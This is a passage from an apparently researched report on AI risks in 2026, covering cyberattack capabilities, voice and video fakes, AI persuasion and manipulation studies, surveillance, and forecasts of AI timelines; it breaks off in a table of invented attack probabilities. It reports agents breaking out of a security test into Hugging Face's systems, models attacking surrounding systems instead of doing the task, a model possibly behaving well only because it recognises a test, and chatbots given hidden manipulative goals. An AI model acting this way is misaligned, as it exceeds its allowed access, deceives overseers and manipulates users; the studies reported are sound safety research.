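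Anthropic's results show a similar rise. In June, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing programs to exploit flaws, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. By late September, Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every test of computer attacks in Anthropic's report, but Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding about Astra, since a model can find new flaws in well-protected software using familiar techniques.

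In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a computer-security test, which shows that models can carry out attacks outside a test's limits.

OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that test to check whether models would attack the systems around them instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never tried, although it is the more capable attacker, so a stronger model is not always more likely to misuse its abilities. But Mowshowitz considers Astra highly aware of being tested, so its good behaviour may not fully carry over to real work.

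### Who benefits when AI finds flaws?

Finding a flaw in a program helps attackers, who can use it until someone repairs it, as well as defenders, who have to know about it before they can repair it. In November OpenAI released a model for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained both to find exploitable flaws and to develop fixes.

Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw that defenders have missed. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, defenders repair 40, and attackers independently find five of the original 50. Each of those five has a one-in-five chance of being unrepaired, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If defenders repair 48 of the 50, the chance falls to about 18%. Better tools for both sides could therefore make software safer, but only if defenders repair nearly everything they find.

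Companies try to give defenders a head start by limiting who can use their models' strongest abilities. Anthropic releases each of its top models in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone but has strong safeguards for computer security and biology, and that organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. OpenAI gives approved testers and defenders greater access to Astra.

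The two groups are hard to tell apart automatically. Axios reports that OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Anthropic has relaxed one restriction and now lets even ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws.

Defenders have been finding more software flaws. Luke Emberson, a researcher at Epoch AI, found that 21 major organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could discover flaws on its own, and its partners in Project Glasswing had already been using it to find and fix them.

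The timing suggests that AI caused much of the rise, but doesn't prove that Mythos alone did, because other companies' models were improving too. Some of the June total may also have been a backlog, since a tool that searches old software for the first time can find many years' worth of flaws at once.

The number of disclosed flaws doesn't show how many of them attackers use. If attackers exploited the same share as before, more disclosures would mean more exploited flaws. That share is hard to measure because attackers may not exploit a flaw until months after its disclosure, and attacks that go unnoticed can't be counted.

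### Why repairs lag behind

Finding software flaws is easier to speed up than fixing them. A program can search for flaws day and night, but someone must then confirm that each one is real, write a fix, and make sure the fix doesn't break anything else. Users remain exposed until they install the new version, which can take a long time for a hospital machine or a factory controller that can't easily be switched off. A published fix can also alert attackers to a flaw that many users still have.

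If a team can repair 10 flaws a week but receives 25 reports, its backlog grows by 15 a week. After ten weeks the backlog is 150, and a new report would wait 15 weeks unless the team dealt with the most serious flaws first.

Large companies can put more people and AI to work on the problem, but much of the world's software depends on small teams or volunteers who can't expand like that.

AI can help repair security flaws as well as find them, and models such as GPT-6 Cyber may shorten the time it takes to write a fix. They will help less with the later steps, because the owner of an old machine still has to find a safe time to update it.

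## What risks come from AI that sounds and looks human?

Many computer break-ins exploit a person instead of a software flaw. For example, an attacker phones an employee, pretends to be a colleague and asks for a password. Text models can already write the script for such a call. Speech models can add a familiar voice that answers questions on the spot, and video generators can add a face. Vision models create a different risk, surveillance, because they can process far more camera footage than any police force could pay people to watch.

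### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

Voice-cloning software can use a recording of someone to read out any text in that person's voice. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) describes two listening tests. In one, participants heard pairs of recordings with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be AI. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. In the other test, people heard one voice at a time and recognised AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time.

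*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* compared cloned voices with voices that software had invented. Listeners judged 41% of the invented voices to be human, 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings. The clones were almost as convincing as the real recordings, partly because listeners doubted so many of the real ones.

In the 2025 conversation test described earlier, by contrast, no system passed for human more than 31% of the time. But those systems had to choose their own words and timing. A fraudster can write the words and use AI only for the voice. The victim may also be frightened and on a bad line, so people are probably worse at recognizing an AI voice in real life than in a quiet test.

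### Can people recognise generated faces and video?

Generated faces became convincing earlier. In a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, 315 people tried to tell real faces from generated ones and were right 48% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. In a Microsoft online quiz published in 2025, more than 12,500 participants correctly classified 62% of pictures as real or generated, and they did better with pictures of people than with landscapes.

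In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 18 real video clips and 18 generated ones, which imitated historical footage, films and nature scenes.

| Type of clip | How often people answered "AI" |
|---|---|
| Real footage | 36% |
| Generated from a written description | 43% |
| Real video extended beyond its original edges | 49% |
| Still picture brought to life | 79% |

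People suspected clips made from a written description only slightly more often than real footage. The ranking of the methods is less reliable, because each method had only six clips and a clip's subject also affected the answers.

A much larger test, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), used videos of crisis events, where a fake could do more damage. It collected three judgements on each of about 17,850 videos. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as AI-generated, but only 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones. They could answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from the smaller test.

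People's confidence in their ability to spot AI videos is a poor guide to their actual skill. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) reports that overconfidence in this ability is associated with intending to share AI videos. This suggests that a fake may spread through people who are sure they would notice it, though it doesn't prove that overconfidence causes sharing.

### Why detectors raise so many false alarms

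Software can look for traces of cloning that people can't hear. Even an accurate detector has trouble when fakes are rare, however. Suppose one phone call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector classifies 95% of real calls and 95% of fake calls correctly. Among 100,000 calls:

1. There are 100 fake calls, and the detector flags 95 of them.
2. There are 99,900 real calls, and it wrongly flags 5% of them, or 4,995.
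3. It flags 5,090 calls in total, of which 95 are fake. That is less than 2%.

The detector is wrong about more than 98% of the calls it flags. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 real calls.

A bank could make the same detector's warnings more reliable by using it only on calls that request a large transfer. If one in ten of those calls were fake, about 68% of the warnings would be right. Hanging up and calling back on a known number is often better, because it works no matter how good the voice clone is.

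### What fraud and election figures show

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues, including the chief financial officer. The case shows that this kind of fraud can work, but not how common it is.

The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, counted $2.95 billion in losses to people impersonating others, such as officials or relatives. These totals show the scale of fraud that AI could make worse, but they don't separate the cases that involved AI, and they leave out losses that victims never reported.

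Campaigns used generated video heavily before the US elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026) reports that this was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The multiple is so large mostly because campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90% of the ads. Some ads used AI in place of stock footage, but one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026). The same article reports that more than 70% of the 220 AI-made videos found by the Wesleyan Media Project did not disclose their use of AI.

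Spending doesn't show whether the ads changed any votes, and nobody seems to have measured that yet. Older evidence suggests the average effect would be small. In 2020, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck combined 59 randomised experiments on ordinary political ads and found that seeing one changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average. A convincing fake might do more than an ordinary ad, especially just before a vote, but it could cause a backlash once exposed.

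### How persuasive is a conversation with AI?

AI can be more persuasive in a conversation than in an ad, because it can respond to each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested this on almost 77,000 people in Britain, with 19 models and 707 political issues. Talking with a model moved people's views 2.9 to 3.6 points further on a 100-point scale than reading a message written by AI. After a month, 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

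Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which messages matched to people's psychology were significantly more persuasive.

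The gains in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the model's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A model that has to produce many factual claims quickly may run out of accurate ones, and few people check claims during a conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that models could also be more persuasive than expert humans. It did not test speech, and there seems to be no similar trial of spoken conversation. A voice could make a model more persuasive by adding warmth or urgency. It could also make the model less persuasive, because speech delivers facts more slowly than text and facts seem to account for much of the persuasion.

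A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI affected behaviour such as signing petitions, but that the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In one of its studies, supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to win signatures. Opinion polls could therefore underestimate AI's effect on political behaviour in some cases and overestimate it in others.

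All these experiments exposed people to a model that was trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people were recruited to use a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and arguing wouldn't arouse suspicion. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants who had a single openly persuasive conversation.

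If opinions follow a bell curve, the open conversation would move someone with average views past about 14% of other people, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion would move them past about 1.4%. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. But if that effect faded at the rate seen in Hackenburg's experiments, after a month it would still be about four times as large as the effect of the hidden persuasion.

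Even a shift as small as 1.4% could decide a close election if it reached every voter. However, the researchers chose basic income as the topic because they expected people to be easy to persuade about it, and voters usually hold firmer views about candidates. To get a larger effect, a company would have to persuade openly, which users and regulators would be more likely to notice.

### Google's level for harmful manipulation

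Google added a critical capability level for manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google doesn't recommend its strictest security for such a model, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

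Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Inventing a deadline to frighten someone into buying a medicine is manipulation. Rational persuasion, such as giving accurate evidence about the medicine, does not count.

Their test of Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health:

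1. Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100.
2. Some then chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, for at least five exchanges. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version and gave it only the goal in another. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.
3. Participants rated their view again and chose whether to act on it, including with money.

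The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between countries and topics. It was least effective on health (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make it more successful, so a company that only counted such tactics in transcripts could misjudge the danger.

Google used a study of 610 people in Britain to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the critical level. The model used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly better at changing minds. In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest effect on beliefs, compared with reading cards, was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as its predecessor's. At that ratio, if 20% of people changed their minds after reading the cards, about 47% would do so after talking to the model.

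Google DeepMind judged this below its alert threshold, but the model card gives no figure for that threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came. Such experiments are also a weak guide to severe harm, since it would be unethical to talk volunteers into ruinous decisions. These experiments used text, and King says Google plans to study sound and video next.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that the model that manipulates most in one task may not do so in another, which suggests that no single score can show how manipulative a model is. The researchers expect no substantial near-term harm from the behaviour they measured, partly because the most extreme results occurred only when instructions openly permitted manipulation.

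Safeguards also vary between companies. The research organisation FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of extreme positions, such as committing crimes, but not whether the attempts would succeed. Its *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro rarely refused.

### Machines that watch and aim

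Cities already record more video than anyone can watch. A thousand cameras produce 24,000 hours of it a day, which would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. A model that used 93 tokens per second of video, as Gemini 2.5 did for long videos, would process about eight billion tokens a day. That would cost about $800 a day at an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens. An operator could then search the footage in ordinary words, for example to find everyone who entered a certain mosque or union office.

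Errors in face recognition are one danger. If a system wrongly matched one passer-by in 1,000 to a list of suspects, it would produce 1,000 false matches for every million people it scanned. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after software matched his photograph to a shop's video. Better accuracy would prevent some wrongful arrests but also make the system more useful to a government that wanted to track its critics.

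Computer vision can also guide weapons. In the war in Ukraine, some drones can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. That makes jamming a weaker defence and leaves less time for a person to notice that the target is wrong. These drones can use small, specialised models, so limits on frontier models would do little to stop them. The dangerous capability levels defined by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't cover surveillance or targeting.

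### Are these harms new, or just cheaper?

All of these risks existed before AI, which is the best argument for calling them old. Swindlers pretended to be relatives in trouble, governments spread propaganda, and secret police kept files on millions of people. Models also seem to persuade largely as people do, by supplying arguments and facts. On this view, existing laws and habits, such as confirming a payment through a second channel, are the right place to start.

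Lower costs can make a rare harm common. Suppose a scam call costs $5 in wages and one call in 1,000 brings in $2,000. The average call brings in $2, so the scam loses money. If AI cuts the cost to ten cents, the average call makes a profit of $1.90. Similarly, the cost of watching recordings used to protect people from surveillance if nobody had a particular reason to watch them.

Most of these harms are old ones that AI makes cheaper to carry out. The strongest case for a new harm is that AI makes voices and video less reliable as evidence. For most of history, hearing a familiar voice answer your questions was good proof of who was speaking, and for decades video was good proof that something had happened. Cheap voice cloning and video generation weaken both kinds of proof, even for people who never encounter a fake. Participants in a study by Sarfraz and colleagues dismissed 36% of real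 clips as AI, so a politician caught on camera can now more believably claim the footage is fake.

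## When do forecasters expect the next levels, and how good is their record?

AI can already clone voices and make convincing fake videos, but it can't yet do some of the things that AI companies' safety frameworks are meant to guard against, such as replacing a whole team of researchers. To predict when it will, most forecasters extend a trend, model what drives progress, or ask a panel of experts.

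### Extending a trend

To extrapolate, a forecaster picks something that has grown steadily, chooses the value that would count as the event, and calculates when the trend gets there. The longest time horizon METR had measured by November 2026 was 27 hours, at 50% success. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings still needed is

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.63.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated, this takes 9.5 months and the date is around September 2027. If it doubles every seven months, the rate METR found in March 2025, it takes 18.4 months and the date is around June 2028.

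The forecast date depends even more on the required success rate. The best public models probably have an 80% horizon of three to seven hours, which is 4.6 to 5.8 doublings short of a month. That horizon would reach a month between April and August 2028 at the faster rate, and between mid-2029 and spring 2030 at the slower one.

All these dates are based on the assumptions that the doubling time stays constant and that a month-long task is a meaningful unit. Ajeya Cotra questions the second assumption in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). A team can't usefully divide an hour-long bug fix, but it can split a month's work on an online shop into parts such as the checkout page and the stock list. If agents could split work in this way, they might handle projects of almost any size once they could reliably do 80-hour tasks. Cotra doubts that this would fully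 work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers to extrapolate coding uplift rather than the time horizon. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used it to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assumed that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a gain that doubles every five months, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive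 in May 2028.

Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound on the uplift in August. Starting from that value would require 8.9 doublings and delay the automated coder until spring 2030. The forecast can therefore shift by two years depending on a starting value that nobody has measured well.

### Modelling inputs and feedback

The AI Futures Project has built a model to estimate what happens if compute grows more slowly or AI takes over more of the research, which a trend line can't show. It simulates the feedback loop between AI and AI research step by step, with compute and human labour as further inputs. The forecasters choose a range for each unknown, such as how fast AI gets better at picking promising experiments, and run the simulation many times with values from those ranges.

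The model includes more causes than a trend line does, but it needs more guesses. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and it leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. The group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

In August the group was encouraged that versions of the model based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the numbers for all three versions. They acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

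Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

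The simpler estimates deserve more weight, because the model gave so little chance to what happened that it is probably flawed. The few simulations that matched the actual outcome may have done so for the wrong reasons. When the group published its new forecast, it had not yet worked out what went wrong. Both kinds of estimate also rely heavily on METR's assessment, which is very uncertain.

### Asking a panel

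Experts can consider things that no formula includes, and a panel's median reduces the influence of extreme opinions. But a median can't correct a mistake that most of the panel makes.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" several times a year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the superforecasters earned that name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They stayed accurate over several years, but their forecasts were about geopolitics.

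The wording of a question can change what an answer means. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all mental work. Panellists first gave the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. They then gave a year, assuming that this happened, and the experts' median was 2050. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance that a median year implies gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. The chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s, although combining medians like this is only approximate.

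Questions about what a panel will believe are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers found an error involving such a question, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The table adds forecasts from four other sources. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains why the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds to the AI Futures Project. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's survey of its staff and the American public.

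| Forecaster | Published | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
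| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI equals the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years; no probability given |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least equals the best experts in every field | By 2030; no probability given |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Same | About 20% before 2029 |
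| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2 June 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2 June 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Anthropic staff | 16 October 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% of staff expect it by 2030 |
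| US adults | 16 October 2026 | Same | 39% of adults expect it by 2030 |

The last two rows are shares of people, not probabilities. For example, if every staff member thought the discovery was 60% likely, the share expecting it would be 100%.

Much of the spread between 2027 and 2050 arises because forecasters are predicting different events. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company that never sells it. The panel's AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, so falling short in one occupation would delay the date. Even one person's forecasts can vary widely with the event. Erdil gives a one-in-five chance of AI better than any expert before 2029, but a median of 2040 for full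 automation. Other forecasts concern power as well as skill. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a forecast of a one-in-three chance of AI able to overthrow the government within a year.

Timing explains some of the rest. The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved its first famous mathematical problems and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Kokotajlo's forecast changed a lot in only about three months. In August he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027.

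Forecasters still disagree. Automating all white-collar work is close to the panel's definition of AGI, yet the experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself by large factors with a fixed supply of compute and little new outside data. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20%.

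Patel bases the case for a fast feedback loop on mathematics, where AI solved famous problems by persistence and by combining existing ideas. Patel argues that the same abilities are useful in AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of study. Patel replies that AI companies need working training methods more than new theories. That is plausible, but a proof checker can easily reject a bad proof, while a training method that works in a small test may fail in a large, expensive run.

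### How has *AI 2027* held up?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later, although people often read the title as their central forecast. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think a later date is more likely than not. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" one.

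The scenario is easier to check than most because it contains many predictions with dates. The table draws on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the AI Futures Project's August update, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Prediction | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
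| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October 2025 |
| Leading company has yearly revenue of $18 billion | 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company has yearly revenue of $38 billion | September 2026 | Anthropic had about $65 billion |
| Best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About seven months behind |
| China merges its companies' AI projects and gives priority to getting compute | Mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |
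| Leading company is secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | Mid-2026 | Doubtful, because companies were not secure against their own agents |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the measurable quantities in the AI 2027 scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would take about 32 months, and the explosive growth it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

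Evidence during 2025 had seemed to count against the scenario. After GPT-5 came out in August, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. Among the forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), only Benjamin Todd moved his forecast to an earlier date during 2025. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's own median forecast for an automated coder had moved to late 2029.

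The blog Second Thoughts criticised the 65% figure more sharply, saying it came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level. Part of that shortfall arose because the scenario's forecasters had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

In 2026 the evidence shifted in the scenario's favor. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028, and everyone in the visualization who changed their forecast between January and April chose an earlier date. In August the group estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November it calculated that, if METR was right about Anthropic, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up had looked like the scenario's weakest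 point and is now the strongest evidence for it, although that evidence comes from one company.

People who dismissed the scenario in 2025 were therefore too early, but it has not yet passed its main test, which is what happens in 2027. Redwood Research predicted in 2025 that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% success by the start of 2028, and this may also still prove right. METR's results suggest that AI will just miss that date even if the length of tasks it can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

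The forecasts that stayed wrong were about people and governments. The authors call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure attention showed no increase. They wonder whether it was the right survey, since AI seems more prominent than it was a year earlier.

### Was Cotra's forecast too low?

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, and continuing the trend since 2019 would bring it to slightly under 20 hours by year-end. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

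In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra found the forecast "much too conservative" within weeks and now guessed over 100 hours. Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, briefly considered that too high, then went back to thinking it was about right.

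By November, METR's best measurement for a public model was 27 hours, close to Cotra's January median and far below her revised guess. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks, and the older set might have given a longer horizon. Cotra had also warned that METR might be unable to measure such long horizons. Still, the January forecast now looks reasonable, and Cotra may have revised it with too much weight on one model, whose horizon METR could only place between 5 and 66 hours.

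### What did the panels miss?

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has mostly underestimated the pace of technical progress. In spring 2026, its experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and its superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Todd joined the panel in 2025 and has compared its forecasts with what happened. He forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but they scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 23% by the same date, also above average, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed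 $100 billion in July.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI solved such a problem 28 years earlier. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

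Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. He placed his forecasts between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. He also misread low scores. Rising from 2% to 4% on a test takes about as much progress as rising from 10% to 20%.

The same period of unexpectedly fast progress caused most of these misses, so they are less independent than their number suggests, and a slowdown could make the next forecasts too high. Forecasters have also overestimated progress before. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. AI company leaders were often too optimistic about dates, but Todd thinks they were only slightly off, and that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

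The size of the error also depends on how easily a program can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who had expected that, on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, time horizons would be about four times as long as METR's. They turned out to be about twenty times as long.

### Why are effects on the economy harder to predict?

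The common mistake in forecasting AI's economic effects has been to expect too much too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced, but that year's computer-using assistants struggled to attract many users. Most of the panel expected no large effects on growth or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there have been none. The panel therefore predicted the economy better than it predicted benchmarks.

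A technical milestone needs only one system to succeed in a test, but an effect on the economy also depends on how many firms adopt the system, which tasks they trust it with and how much time it saves after people check its work. Suppose AI can do 75% of the tasks in an office, the firm uses it for a third of those, and it halves the time each one takes. The firm then saves 12.5% of working time (0.75 × ⅓ × ½). A forecaster who got the 75% right but assumed the firm would use AI for all of those tasks would predict 37.5%.

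*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's survey, reports that 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees largely agreed about what AI could already do but had different expectations for 2030. On average, employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while Americans with jobs expected 28%. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median projected growth rate of the American economy in 2030 was 17.1% for employees and 5.4% for the public. Different beliefs about how much time AI saves were the largest contributor to this gap.

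Anthropic's employees know the newest systems better than most people do, but many of them do the kind of work that AI speeds up most. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who used AI at work, 59% of the employees and 26% of the public said it cut the time needed for a suitable task by at least three quarters. A forecast that applies the employees' experience to hospitals or building sites could be badly wrong about the economy even if it is right about AI.

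Even people who expect superintelligence soon may see obstacles to using today's AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

AI companies' dangerous capability levels are mostly technical milestones, so the panels' errors are a reason to expect these levels somewhat earlier than a panel's median forecast. The case for this is strongest for computer attacks, because success is easy to check, and weaker for biological weapons.

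## Does a dangerous capability mean that harm is near?

Several other things must happen before a model that could help with a serious attack harms anyone. Someone who wants to cause harm must get access to the model, get past its safeguards, and supply whatever it can't, such as money, materials or practical skill. The attack must then get through the victims' defences. For a model to cause harm on its own, it must tend to act against people's wishes, have access to the computers it would need, and evade whoever is monitoring it.

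### From ability to harm

Suppose a group wants to carry out a damaging attack. These chances are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The group gets access to a capable enough model | 50% |
| It gets past the safeguards | 20% |
| It has the other means it needs | 10% |
| The victims' defences fail | 10% |

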